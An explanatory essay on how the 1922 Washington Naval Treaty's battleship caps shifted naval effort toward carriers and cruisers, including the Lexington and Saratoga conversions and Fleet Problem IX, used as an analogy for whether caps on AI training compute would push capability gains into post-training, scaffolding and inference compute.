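# How naval power moved from capped battleships to carriers and submarines, and whether AI capability could move the same way

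## What did the Washington Naval Treaty limit, and why compare it with limits on AI training?

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. It capped the total tonnage of each navy's battleships, limited the size and guns of new ones, and halted nearly all battleship building for ten years. It set a separate, looser cap on aircraft carriers and did not limit the number of cruisers, submarines or aircraft. Two treaties signed in London in 1930 and 1936 revised these terms before the Second World War ended the arrangement.

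In that war, especially in the Pacific, carriers and submarines did much of what most admirals in 1921 had expected battleships to do. Historians disagree about how much the treaty contributed to this change. The episode is relevant to artificial intelligence because several laws and proposals single out one ingredient of an AI system, the computation used to train it, much as the diplomats at Washington singled out battleship tonnage. Developers can make a system more capable in other ways, just as navies could use other kinds of ships.

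### What the ships were for

In 1921, navies built their plans around the battleship, a thickly armoured ship that carried the heaviest guns afloat and was built to fight other battleships. The American *Maryland*, one of the newest, displaced 32,600 tons and had eight guns with a calibre, or bore width, of 16 inches. A battlecruiser carried guns of similar size but had less armour so that it could go faster. The British battlecruiser *Hood*, at 41,200 tons, was bigger than any battleship in service. The treaty classed both types as capital ships.

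Cruisers, which were smaller than battleships, scouted for the battle fleet, guarded merchant shipping in distant seas and hunted the enemy's. Destroyers, smaller still, screened the big ships against torpedoes and fired their own. A submarine could sink a ship many times its size, but it was slow under water and had to surface to recharge its batteries, so it could seldom travel with a fleet. Submarines had been most successful against merchant shipping. In the First World War, German submarines devastated Britain's merchant marine and helped bring the United States into the war, according to a 2010 U.S. Naval Institute history of the naval treaties.

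The aircraft carrier, a ship with a flat deck where aircraft took off and landed, was new, and only a handful existed. Carrier aircraft searched for the enemy and reported where the fleet's shells were falling. They could also drop bombs or torpedoes, though few senior officers yet thought this would decide a battle.

### Why the battleship was the yardstick

Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921. He told the delegates that, according to his naval experts, capital-ship tonnage "may fairly be taken" to measure the relative strength of navies. In the same speech (Harding and Hughes, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1921), he added that the smaller fighting ships should stand in a reasonable relation to the capital ships that each power kept, a condition that turned out to matter a good deal.

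Capital ships served as the yardstick because only a capital ship could stand up to another's fire. A navy with more of them could drive the enemy's from the sea or shut them up in port, leaving its own cruisers and transports free to move. Capital ships were also easy to count, since each took years to build in a yard that was hard to hide, and cost so much that few countries could afford many. The United States had already spent more than $330 million on the fifteen unfinished capital ships that Hughes offered to scrap.

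Some people at the time questioned whether the battleship was still the basis of sea power. Jutland, the one great clash of battle fleets in the war, had been indecisive, and Colonel Billy Mitchell of the US Army Air Service was insisting that bombs could sink battleships. The British Admiralty and a government sub-committee looked into whether to concentrate on submarines and aeroplanes instead. In August 1921 Leo Amery, the Admiralty's Financial Secretary, told the House of Commons that nothing had emerged to change the accepted view that the capital ship was the basis of sea power, according to a press report headed *Naval Policy*. The Dominion's *The British Naval Programme* (1921) reports him adding that the day of "capital aircraft or of the capital submarine had not come yet". Amery was hardly neutral, since he was asking for money for four new capital ships. But his wording, some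 three months before the Washington conference opened, allowed that such a day might come.

### The cap on capital ships

Hughes proposed to stop the naval arms race where it stood. The United States had a large building programme under way. Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018) explains that Japan was working towards eight new battleships and eight new battlecruisers, while Britain, which would once have outbuilt both countries, had come out of the war nearly bankrupt. Hughes's plan called for scrapping about 846,000 tons of American capital ships, 583,000 tons of British and 449,000 tons of Japanese, including ships still under construction. Ninety days of bargaining changed the details but left the core of the capital-ship plan in place.

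The figures in the table come from Articles IV and VII of the treaty, which HM Stationery Office printed in 1924 as *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*. The second and fourth columns of numbers are calculated by division.

| Power | Capital ships, total tons | Ships of 35,000 tons that fit | Carriers, total tons | Ships of 27,000 tons that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
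| United States | 525,000 | 15 | 135,000 | 5 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 15 | 135,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 9 | 81,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 5 | 60,000 | 2 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 5 | 60,000 | 2 |

The capital-ship totals stand in the ratio 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.67 : 1.67. The figure of 1.75 sometimes given for France and Italy does not follow from the treaty's tonnages. Each total is a whole multiple of 35,000 tons because Article V set that as the maximum displacement of a new capital ship. The treaty therefore in effect allowed fifteen full-sized battleships each to the two largest navies and nine to Japan. Article VI limited the guns on new capital ships to 16 inches.

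These totals governed replacements, although many summaries read as if they described the fleets of 1922. The treaty named every existing ship that each power could keep, and those ships came to 500,650 tons for the United States, 580,450 for the British Empire and 301,320 for Japan. After the United States and Britain completed a few permitted ships and scrapped older ones to make room, the American figure would rise to 525,850 tons and the British would fall to 558,950. Hughes meant Britain's extra tonnage to compensate for its ships being older, since it had stopped building earlier. Year-by-year tables then reduced the fleets in stages, so that in 1942 the United States and Britain would each have fifteen capital ships and Japan nine.

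The treaty also paused building. With a few small exceptions, no power could lay down a capital ship (start building it by laying its keel) until 12 November 1931, ten years after Hughes's speech. Britain could build two new ships immediately, within the 35,000-ton limit, and the United States could finish two that were already well advanced. France and Italy, whose fleets were older and weaker, could lay down new ships in 1927, 1929 and 1931. After the pause, a power could replace a ship twenty years after its completion and could start work on the replacement when the old ship was seventeen.

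The treaty also closed off the obvious ways around these limits. A country could add up to 3,000 tons to each ship it kept, but only to protect it against attack from the air or by submarine. It could not thicken the side armour or fit bigger guns, apart from some allowances for France, Italy and one British ship. The owner of a discarded ship had to remove its guns, turrets, fire-control instruments and other fittings within six months. Within eighteen months, it had to sink the ship, break it up or turn it into a target, though it could keep only one target ship at a time. The rebuilding rule shows that the negotiators, who measured naval power by battleships, also expected aircraft and submarines to attack them.

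Japan had wanted more than three-fifths of the American total because its planners thought they needed 70 per cent to win a battle in the western Pacific. It accepted the lower ratio in return for Article XIX, under which the United States, Britain and Japan froze their fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific. An American fleet that crossed the ocean would then have no strong base near the fighting.

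### How the treaty weighed a ship

All these numbers depend on how a ship's displacement is defined. Displacement is the weight of the water the ship pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight, and it changes by thousands of tons depending on what is on board. Each navy stated it differently, so a limit of 35,000 tons would have meant something different in each country if the treaty had not defined the term.

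The treaty measured ships by standard displacement. Part 4 of its second chapter defines this as the displacement of a ship "complete, fully manned, engined, and equipped ready for sea". The figure includes ammunition, stores, provisions and drinking water, but excludes fuel and reserve feed water, the spare fresh water that a steamship carries for its boilers. A ton meant 2,240 pounds. Ships already complete kept their old national tonnage ratings, so the tonnages in the lists of retained ships are not strictly comparable.

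Leaving out the fuel was a concession to the Americans, whose ships needed large fuel tanks to cross the Pacific, whereas Italian ships could operate within the Mediterranean. If fuel had counted, a 35,000-ton American ship would have had less weight left for guns and armour than an Italian one. Naval Gazing, the source of this account, notes that no ship was ever in the condition the definition describes. The definition still worked as a measure because it gave a single number that all sides could calculate, although it deliberately excluded fuel, on which a ship's usefulness depended.

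Enforcement was light by later standards. Each power had to tell the others the name of any capital ship or carrier it meant to replace, the date it laid the new keel, and the new ship's standard displacement and main dimensions. The treaty did not provide for inspections. Japan in particular went on to cheat on tonnage, though large excesses were hard to hide because a ship that is far too heavy floats visibly lower in the water.

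### The separate cap on carriers

Carriers needed their own rules. The treaty defined a capital ship as any warship, other than a carrier, that exceeded 10,000 tons or had a gun of more than 8 inches. An effective carrier would exceed 10,000 tons, so without a separate category it would have used up battleship tonnage or broken the limit on smaller ships. Hughes had suggested 80,000 tons of carriers each for the United States and Britain and 48,000 for Japan. The treaty allowed 69 per cent more, at 135,000 and 81,000 tons, which kept the 5 to 3 ratio between the American and Japanese fleets. France and Italy were allowed 60,000 tons each, a larger share of the total than they had in battleships. The American carrier allowance was about a quarter of the battleship allowance, a generous amount for a type of ship that had not yet fought a battle.

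Article IX limited each carrier to 27,000 tons. But a power could build two carriers of up to 33,000 tons each within its total carrier tonnage, and could build them on the hulls of capital ships it would otherwise have had to scrap. Several cancelled battlecruisers were completed as carriers under this clause.

The treaty allowed a carrier to have guns of up to 8 inches, the same as a cruiser, but no more than ten that exceeded 6 inches, or eight if the ship exceeded 27,000 tons. It did not limit the number of anti-aircraft guns or guns of 5 inches or less. The negotiators wanted to stop anyone from building a battleship with a flight deck and calling it a carrier. For the same reason, the treaty defined a carrier as a ship "designed for the specific and exclusive purpose of carrying aircraft".

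Article VIII also shows how unsettled the carrier still was. It declared every carrier in existence or under construction on 12 November 1921 experimental and let its owner replace it at any time, whereas a battleship had to serve for twenty years first. A navy could therefore learn from its first carriers and replace them without losing any of its allowance.

### What the treaty left open

Hughes wanted to cap nearly every type of warship in proportion, including submarines, cruisers and destroyers. Most of his plan for those three types failed, which left large gaps in the final treaty.

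- Any carrier of 10,000 tons or less fell outside the definition of a carrier, so it used up none of the carrier allowance.
- Cruisers and destroyers had a limit on the individual ship, 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and none on how many a navy could build. Hughes had proposed 450,000 tons of them each for the United States and Britain and 270,000 for Japan. The British thought that they needed 70 cruisers to police their empire, far more than the Americans or Japanese would accept, and the delegates gave up on a total.
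- Submarines escaped too, after Britain tried to ban them and France refused. Only the general limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns applied, and no submarine of the day came anywhere near that size.
- Aircraft were never on the table. The American proposal itself explained why: navies could readily adapt commercial types, so a limit was not practicable.

The treaty also did not limit a new battleship's speed, the thickness of its armour, the power of its shells or the instruments that aimed its guns. A navy could spend as much as it liked on improving a 35,000-ton ship and training its crew.

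When France deposited its ratification in August 1923, its representative declared that the tonnage ratios for capital ships and carriers did not express the relative importance of each power's maritime interests and could not be extended to other kinds of ship.

The failure to cap the smaller ships also made capital-ship tonnage a less reliable measure of naval strength. Hughes had defended it as a fair measure on the understanding that the rest of the fleet would stay in proportion to it. Once the conference dropped the limits meant to maintain that proportion, two navies with equal capital-ship tonnage could differ by any amount in smaller ships. The cap still held down the number of battleships, but battleship tonnage became less and less useful for judging which navy was stronger.

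### The treaties of 1922, 1930 and 1936

The negotiators knew that new technology might make the treaty outdated. Article XXI obliged the United States to arrange a conference eight years after the treaty came into force, to consider changes "in view of possible technical and scientific developments". The powers ended up meeting sooner than that, and more than once. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* reproduces the London agreement of 1930, and the New Zealand General Assembly's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1936) is an official printing of the last of the three treaties.

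| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 February 1922 | Five powers sign the Washington treaty. It takes effect on 17 August 1923. |
| 1927 | A conference at Geneva breaks up without agreement on cruisers. |
| 22 April 1930 | The first London treaty extends the battleship pause to the end of 1936 and brings carriers of every size under the carrier rules. The United States, Britain and Japan accept totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. |
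| December 1934 | Japan gives two years' notice that it will leave the Washington treaty. |
| 15 January 1936 | Japan walks out of the second London conference. |
| 25 March 1936 | The United States, France and Britain, with Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India, sign the second London treaty, to run until the end of 1942. |
| 31 December 1936 | The Washington treaty and most of the first London treaty expire. |

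The 1936 treaty limited the size of individual ships but set no total for any type, so a navy could build as many as it could pay for. It instead required its members to announce each year's building programme and to give four months' notice before laying a keel. It kept the 35,000-ton limit for a battleship and lowered the limit on its guns to 14 inches, which would go back up to 16 if any of the Washington powers refused to join. It also cut the largest permitted carrier to 23,000 tons.

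From 1922 to 1930, the treaty system limited battleships and, to a lesser degree, large carriers. From 1930 to 1936, it limited nearly every kind of warship in the three largest navies. After that, money and shipyards limited what navies could build.

### The AI terms

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer adjusts until the model performs well. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text and other data, one fragment at a time. Developers score the model by its pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. For years, pretraining took most of the computation used to make a model.

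Post-training is all the training that follows a model's initial training. Its main method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, such as a mathematics or programming problem, and the training process rewards successful outputs so that the model becomes more likely to produce similar ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after the initial training. The report uses "post-training" broadly, to include letting a model use more computation when it answers. It is better to treat that separately, since a law that counts training might cover post-training but miss the computation used to answer.

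Inference compute is the computation that a trained model uses when somebody runs it. A short answer takes little. A "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it replies, can take much more, and running many copies on one job takes more still. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or other copies of itself to work with. A developer can improve the scaffolding and have a more useful system within hours, without any training or change to the model's parameters.

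The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that goes into training a model. For a model of conventional design there is a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of a word in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 in 2025, an estimate from the safety report that Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* passes on.

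Training compute appeals to regulators for some of the reasons that tonnage appealed to Hughes. It is a single number that a developer can work out before training starts, and a large amount of it requires expensive machines that few organisations own. It also leaves out whatever the model will consume in use, just as the treaty's measure, standard displacement, left out the fuel a ship would burn at sea.

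A legal limit on AI training could be a threshold or a cap. Developers who go above a threshold take on duties, such as testing a model or reporting on it, but may continue if they accept them. A cap forbids going higher. The Washington treaty set caps, so it is a closer parallel to a proposal that would stop developers from training beyond a certain size.

### The question

The worry that capping one weapon encourages the buildup of another is older than AI regulation. Michael Krepon, a specialist in nuclear arms control, wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012) that the Washington treaty "re-channeled the competition" into heavy cruisers and submarines, and he called the ten-year holiday in battleship building a fiction for that reason. Calling it a fiction goes too far, because the holiday did stop the building of nearly all new battleships for years, wherever the money and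 talent went next.

What he describes can be called displacement of effort, meaning the movement of money, skill and power from a limited category to one that is limited less or not at all. The term is unrelated to a ship's displacement. The concern soon arose in AI. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that governments were writing rules on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs lead to more capable models, just as the leading companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. The companies made this shift because it was worthwhile, without any cap forcing them to.

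Figures since then support the second half of that argument. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes a capability index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year among models that do not reason. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the group notes that progress sped up at roughly the time the leading developers turned to reasoning models and put more into reinforcement learning. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two groups of models also differ in other ways, including how much pretraining they had. The gap between 14 and 6 therefore does not measure what post-training and inference compute would achieve if pretraining stood still.

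If governments agreed on a maximum for pretraining and everyone obeyed it, developers would still have their engineers, their machines and their reasons to compete. They could put all of these into post-training, scaffolding and inference compute, but that might not make up for the lost pretraining. A navy that could not build a battleship could build three cruisers for the same tonnage, but the three together might still have to run from the battleship. Carriers, however, could eventually sink battleships. Judging a cap on any single input to power therefore requires finding out where the effort goes instead and how much power it produces there.

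## How did cancelled battlecruisers become aircraft carriers?

When the treaty limited battleships, navies put some of that effort into converting ships they had already begun into aircraft carriers. In 1922 the United States and Japan agreed to scrap unfinished battleships and battlecruisers, but a clause in the treaty let each power complete two of them as carriers. The American *Lexington* and *Saratoga* took up about half of their country's carrier allowance, and the Japanese *Akagi* and *Kaga* took up about two-thirds of theirs. Britain and France also converted big-gun ships into carriers, though they did not need the clause to do so.

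### The conversion clause

The delegates settled the carrier totals on 30 December 1921. A press report the next day, Papers Past's *Washington Conference*, gave the totals as five ships each for the United States and Britain and three for Japan. Within two weeks the American naval delegates asked for an exception so they could complete two of their unfinished battlecruisers as carriers. This would avoid wasting some of the money already spent on the hulls. They may also have doubted that Congress would pay for new carriers.

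Hughes disliked the idea because he thought it went against the spirit of the conference. He would have preferred to destroy all the unfinished ships, as German crews had sunk their own fleet at Scapa Flow in 1919. Arthur Balfour, the chief British delegate, was also inclined to refuse. The American officers replied that removing the heavy guns and nearly all the armour would reduce a battlecruiser from more than 43,000 tons to about 33,000. Japan, which had a battlecruiser and a battleship well advanced, supported the Americans, and the exception went into Article IX.

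This exception raised the limit from 27,000 tons to 33,000 for two carriers in each navy. The article, as printed by HM Stationery Office, lets a power build them, "in order to effect economy", from any two ships, finished or unfinished, that it would otherwise have to scrap. Article XIII barred navies from turning any other ship on the scrapping lists back into a warship.

The clause left each navy's total carrier tonnage allowance unchanged. Each 33,000-ton carrier used 6,000 tons more of it than an ordinary 27,000-ton one, so a navy that built both of the larger ships would have bigger carriers but fewer of them. After two such ships, the United States would have room for only two more of 27,000 tons and a small one of 15,000 tons. Japan would have only 15,000 tons left.

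The US Navy estimated that a new carrier would cost $27.1 million and that converting a battlecruiser would cost $22.4 million, a modest saving of $4.7 million, or 17 per cent. But it had already spent $6.7 million on each hull, so a converted carrier would cost $29.1 million in total, $2 million more than a new one. Conversion was still cheaper in 1922, since scrapping the hull would not have recovered the $6.7 million. The estimates turned out to be far too low, and the finished ships cost about $45 million each.

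Apart from the money, conversion appealed to American officers because they had wanted large carriers since before the conference. The Naval Historical Center's *Aircraft Carrier Preliminary Design Drawings* includes three new carriers of between 25,500 and 35,000 tons that the Navy's designers sketched in November 1920, and two more of 39,000 tons that they drew in 1921. Congress approved no carriers in its budgets for 1920 and 1921. By the summer of 1921, some plans for turning the battlecruisers into carriers were already under way, according to Warship Projects' *Washington Cherry Trees I./ Part 3*, an enthusiast's history of the American battlecruisers. The Navy therefore already had a use in mind for the hulls it was about to lose when the conference began.

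### *Lexington* and *Saratoga*

The United States had laid down six battlecruisers of the *Lexington* class, and the treaty's scrapping table lists all six. The Navy chose to convert *Lexington* and *Saratoga* because they were the closest to completion. By 18 February 1922, twelve days after the signing, its designers had drawn the converted ship. Naval Historical Center's *U.S. AirPlane Carriers No. 1 & 2* (2008) reproduces the drawing, which is for a carrier 850 feet long at the waterline, with eight 8-inch guns, electric drive and a speed of 34 knots.

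The drawing gives the ship's weight as 38,830 tons by normal displacement, the Navy's customary measure, which included some fuel. It also gives a weight of 33,000 tons under the treaty's definition, which excluded fuel. But the Navy's constructors expected each ship to weigh nearly 36,000 tons even under that definition, almost 3,000 tons too heavy.

The designers could have saved weight by removing half the machinery, but the Navy would not accept the loss of about 7 knots. Instead, the designers used the treaty's rule for rebuilding old ships, which allowed up to 3,000 tons of added protection against air or submarine attack. The rule let a country equip "existing tonnage" with extra deck armour or with bulges, compartments along the outside of the hull that absorb the explosion of a torpedo.

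The negotiators apparently meant the rule for ships already in service that would need better protection later. The Americans applied it to two ships still under construction. They treated up to 3,000 tons of each as protection against air and submarine attack, excluded that weight, and listed each ship at 33,000 tons. No other power challenged them.

The treaty's wording makes this reading hard to defend. It defines standard displacement as the displacement of the ship "complete", and protection installed before completion is part of the complete ship. The best argument for the American position is that the treaty does not define "existing tonnage" and that a half-built hull did exist. Either way, the United States gained 6,000 tons of carrier that did not count against its total, under a rule that the negotiators wrote to restrict rebuilding.

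The conversion left the hull much as it was. The constructors reduced the height of the side armour and extended the hull up to the flight deck, enclosing the hangar. Compared with a purpose-built carrier, the converted ship would have better protection against torpedoes and more room for bombs, but 16 per cent less hangar space, a slightly lower speed and a narrower stern for aircraft to land on. Its eight 8-inch guns were the most that the treaty allowed a carrier of that size. Warship Projects explains that the Navy thought them necessary against 10,000-ton cruisers with guns of the same calibre, a type the same treaty had just created.

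Tight budgets slowed the work, and the two ships did not enter service until late 1927. Each could carry more than 80 aircraft and steam at 33 knots, much faster than any battleship in the American fleet. The Navy's only other carrier was *Langley*, a converted coal ship that it used mainly for experiments.

### The Japanese, French and British conversions

Japan chose two battlecruisers, *Amagi* and *Akagi*, for conversion. On 1 September 1923 the Great Kantō earthquake damaged *Amagi* beyond repair in the naval yard at Yokosuka. Japan replaced it with *Kaga*, a battleship that was waiting to be scrapped and was several knots slower than *Akagi*. The treaty allowed the change because the clause covered any two condemned ships.

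Japan declared both ships at 26,900 tons, just under the ordinary limit for a carrier. It had therefore used the clause to save condemned hulls but, on paper, had not used the higher limit of 33,000 tons. The ships probably weighed more, but the declared figures are the ones that matter for Japan's total, because the other powers had to rely on what Japan told them.

France built *Béarn* on the hull of an unfinished *Normandie*-class battleship. The treaty required only the United States, Britain and Japan to scrap unfinished capital ships, so France needed no special permission. *Béarn* displaced 28,400 tons fully loaded, but only about 22,000 by the treaty's measure. According to *Carrier Evolution IV* (MacDonald, 1962), its top speed of 21.5 knots severely limited its usefulness. It spent most of the Second World War ferrying aircraft.

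Britain had barely started its four new battlecruisers, and instead converted *Furious*, *Courageous* and *Glorious*. These were fast, thinly armoured ships from the First World War that it classed as light cruisers, even though *Courageous* and *Glorious* each had four 15-inch guns. The treaty lists none of the three among the capital ships that Britain could keep or had to scrap. *Furious* had operated aircraft since 1917, and the U.S. Navy counts it among the carriers that the treaty treated as experimental. The conversion of *Glorious* lasted from 1924 to 1930 and produced a carrier that MacDonald puts at 26,500 tons, again below the ordinary limit.

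Of these eight ships, only *Lexington* and *Saratoga* depended on the higher limit. *Akagi* and *Kaga* depended on the permission to reuse condemned hulls. The three British ships and *Béarn* could have become carriers under the treaty's ordinary rules. Navies were evidently willing to convert large hulls without the special clause, which mainly let the Americans keep two of the biggest.

### What the rest of the American allowance bought

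*Lexington* and *Saratoga* together counted for 66,000 tons, which left the United States 69,000 tons of its 135,000-ton carrier allowance. If the Navy had counted the ships at their full 36,000 tons each, it would have had 63,000 left. Some officers questioned putting so much of a fixed allowance into two ships, and the Navy spent several years working out how to use the remainder.

In 1927 the US Navy's General Board, a group of senior officers who advised on shipbuilding, recommended building one 13,800-ton carrier in each of the next five years. The board got that size by dividing the 69,000 tons the treaty still allowed for carriers by five. Officers also gave military reasons for small carriers. Rear Admiral William Moffett, the head of naval aviation, argued from British and Japanese experience that several small carriers could keep more aircraft in operation than a few large ones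 of the same total tonnage. The commander of the fleet complained the same year that his battleships had no carrier with them where planes could land after spotting where the ships' shells fell.

Congress authorised only the first of the five, *Ranger*, in February 1929. It was named after one of the scrapped battlecruisers. The Board had settled the basic design before *Lexington* and *Saratoga* entered service, so it could not draw on experience with them. Their officers later asked for an extra lift further aft, and for workshops further forward because vibration made precise work impossible at 22 knots or more. But the lowest bid to build *Ranger* was about $2.2 million over budget, so the Navy gave up the extra lift, the new position for the workshops, the deck catapults and the torpedo planes. *Ranger* entered service in 1934 with room for 75 aircraft, nearly as many as a ship more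 than twice its size, but it weighed 700 tons more than planned.

Even before *Ranger* was launched, the Board had changed its mind and concluded that a carrier needed at least 20,000 tons to be effective. A memorandum of May 1931 listed what the smaller design lacked: a speed of 32.5 knots, better protection against bombs and torpedoes, and four fast lifts. The Navy got two ships of about 20,000 tons, *Yorktown* and *Enterprise*, and had to fit its next carrier, *Wasp*, into the remaining tonnage.

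The table uses MacDonald's tonnages, with *Enterprise* at the same figure as *Yorktown* because the two ships were nearly identical. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

| Carrier | Entered service | Tons counted | Left of 135,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lexington* | 1927 | 33,000 | 102,000 |
| *Saratoga* | 1927 | 33,000 | 69,000 |
| *Ranger* | 1934 | 14,500 | 54,500 |
| *Yorktown* | 1937 | 19,800 | 34,700 |
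| *Enterprise* | 1938 | 19,800 | 14,900 |
| *Wasp* | 1940 | 14,700 | 200 |

After *Yorktown* and *Enterprise*, the Board asked for a ship of 15,200 tons to replace *Langley*. That is exactly the treaty tonnage that would have been left if *Ranger* had weighed 13,800 tons as planned and the two larger ships 20,000 each. *Wasp*, which the Navy ordered in March 1934, was 500 tons smaller than the Board had requested and had a top speed of 29.5 knots, against 33.6 for *Yorktown* on trials. It was built to fit the tonnage remaining under the treaty, but it joined the fleet more than three years after the treaty had expired.

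The cap on carriers therefore encouraged the Navy to try a small carrier, which it soon judged too small, and later resulted in a slower ship than the Navy would have chosen. Congress constrained the Navy at least as much for most of the period. For more than six years after *Lexington* and *Saratoga* entered service, the United States did not complete another carrier, although most of its 69,000 tons was still available.

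### The Japanese allowance, and two that went mostly unused

By Japan's declared figures, *Akagi* and *Kaga* used 53,800 of its 81,000 tons. That left 27,200 tons, enough for one more carrier of the largest ordinary size or two of about the size of *Ranger*. If Japan had listed *Akagi* and *Kaga* at 33,000 tons each, it would have had only 15,000 tons left.

Japan at first used none of its remaining carrier tonnage. It planned its next carrier, *Ryūjō*, at 8,000 tons so that the ship would not count toward the limit. The London treaty of 1930 then brought small carriers into the total, which left Japan less room than it had expected. It planned its next two carriers, *Sōryū* and *Hiryū*, at about 10,000 tons each to fit. Both were much heavier when built, as Japan was by then leaving the treaties.

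France and Italy used far less of their carrier allowances. France was allowed 60,000 tons and completed only *Béarn*, which took up little more than a third of that. Italy had the same allowance and completed no carriers before the war. Countries put effort into the carriers they were allowed only if they had the money and a use for them. The United States and Japan had a stronger reason to build them for the Pacific than Italy had for the Mediterranean, where aircraft could reach much of the sea from land.

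### What the large carriers showed in exercises

The US Navy tested its ships in annual exercises called Fleet Problems, in which two sides fought a mock campaign and umpires ruled on the damage. *Lexington* and *Saratoga* first took part in Fleet Problem IX, in January 1929. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX* calls it the first test of an independent carrier task force. Each side had one of the two carriers. Black had to disable the Panama Canal, and Blue had to defend it.

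Admiral William Pratt, who commanded Black, planned to take *Saratoga* south towards the Galápagos Islands with battleships, destroyers and a cruiser, then turn north to attack from an unexpected direction. The Navy could not afford enough fuel for all the destroyers to take that route. Rear Admiral Joseph Reeves, who commanded the battle fleet's aircraft, proposed that *Saratoga* make the run at high speed with a single light cruiser, *Omaha*, and Pratt agreed. The fuel shortage therefore helped bring about the run that people remember the exercise for. The run also depended on the engines *Saratoga* had kept from the battlecruiser design, because a carrier only as fast as a battleship could not have done the same.

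*Saratoga* began launching 70 aircraft at 5:48 a.m. on 26 January, about 140 miles from the canal's southern entrance. The aircraft reached the locks at Miraflores and Gatun at about seven o'clock and took the defenders completely by surprise. The umpires ruled that both sets of locks were destroyed and the canal was out of action. Black lost no aircraft to the enemy, although several ran low on fuel and had to land and surrender. Time's *Canal Destroyed* put the number of aircraft at 45, but the figure of 70 comes from the Navy's historians and is probably more accurate.

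The carriers themselves fared badly. On the day before the raid, a false report of the Black battleships' position led *Lexington* to launch a strike while they were only 15 miles away, hidden by a squall. The battleships opened fire before *Lexington* could get away. By the rules it should have been sunk, but the umpires wanted to keep it in the exercise, so they ruled it heavily damaged and cut its speed to 18 knots. After *Saratoga* had launched its aircraft, Blue battleships found it in fog and the umpires ruled it sunk. They then ruled that a Blue submarine had sunk it again, but let it carry on. The two carriers later fought each other with their 8-inch guns at a range of about nine miles.

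The senior admirals drew different lessons. Admiral Henry Wiley, who commanded the fleet, devoted half of his report to aviation and worried about how often the carriers, especially *Saratoga*, had been in danger. Pratt thought such a decisive result was worth risking or even losing the carrier. That was defensible when the target was the Panama Canal, but less attractive for a navy with only two such ships.

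The raid was also an easier test than a fleet battle because canal locks cannot move and the attackers knew exactly where the locks were. The umpires' ruling was evidence that a fast carrier could deliver a large surprise attack far from its own battleships, but not that the aircraft of 1929 could sink a moving battleship. The losses were also evidence that carriers were vulnerable to battleships. In poor visibility, neither carrier's aircraft had kept enemy battleships from coming within range, and *Lexington* escaped only because of its speed and the umpires' leniency.

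The Navy nonetheless gave carriers a more independent role. In Fleet Problem X in March 1930, it treated them as a complete tactical unit that would work with cruisers and destroyers as "a high-speed striking force", according to *Carrier Evolution VI*. The battleships that had sunk *Saratoga* in the earlier mock battle could not have kept up with such a force.

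## How did navies use the exemptions, and did later treaties close them?

Converting a condemned hull used up part of a navy's carrier allowance, but ships outside the capped categories didn't count against any allowance, so navies had good reason to build those as well. They began with large cruisers. Later Japan designed a carrier small enough to fall outside the legal definition of a carrier, the United States drew plans for cruisers with flight decks, and Japan built support ships that it could turn into carriers. The treaties of 1930 and 1936 dealt with most of these routes, but Japan refused to sign the 1936 treaty.

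### Cruisers built to the limit

The Washington treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but let each navy build as many as it liked. Both limits were well above normal practice. *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning 1994) puts the usual First World War cruiser at 6,000 to 7,500 tons and notes that British and American cruisers had mostly carried 6-inch guns. Within five years all five signatories were building cruisers with 8-inch guns, which became known as treaty cruisers. On the eve of the Geneva talks in 1927, *Time* counted 14 in the British navy, four in the Japanese, three in the French and two in the Italian, along with two American ones under construction. Each cost about $10 million and could reach 35 knots.

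Navies built cruisers up to the treaty limit because none wanted its ships to meet stronger ones. An 8-inch shell weighed 250 pounds, compared with 100 pounds for a 6-inch shell. Crews could load the lighter shell by hand and fire faster, but the US Navy's General Board preferred the heavier gun. It reasoned that the side with more heavy guns had won every action in the First World War.

The Board also wanted its cruisers to steam 10,000 miles without refuelling, which required a large hull. They needed this range because the United States had few naval bases in the Pacific, and the Washington treaty stopped it from building new ones in the western Pacific. The treaty that capped American battleships therefore gave the Navy a reason to want bigger cruisers.

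American officers had also wanted 10,000-ton cruisers before the conference. In 1920 the Board received a plan for ten scout cruisers of that size, modeled on the British *Hawkins* class, 9,750-ton ships with 7.5-inch guns that Britain had designed to hunt German raiders. Hughes followed the Board's advice when he proposed the cruiser limit in December 1921, so the limit matched the size the Americans wanted, which was slightly above that of the largest recent cruisers.

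Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, quotes the naval historian Stephen Roskill as saying that the conference "ensured a substantial increase in the size and armament" of cruisers. The 1920 plan suggests that some of this increase would have happened anyway. The treaty probably did more to spread large cruisers among navies than to make them larger, because each navy now knew how large its rivals' cruisers would be. Admiral Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, told the British Cabinet in 1927 that the Washington treaty had forced the treaty cruiser on Britain. His claim is fair as to the number of such ships, but Britain's own *Hawkins* class had started the trend towards building them.

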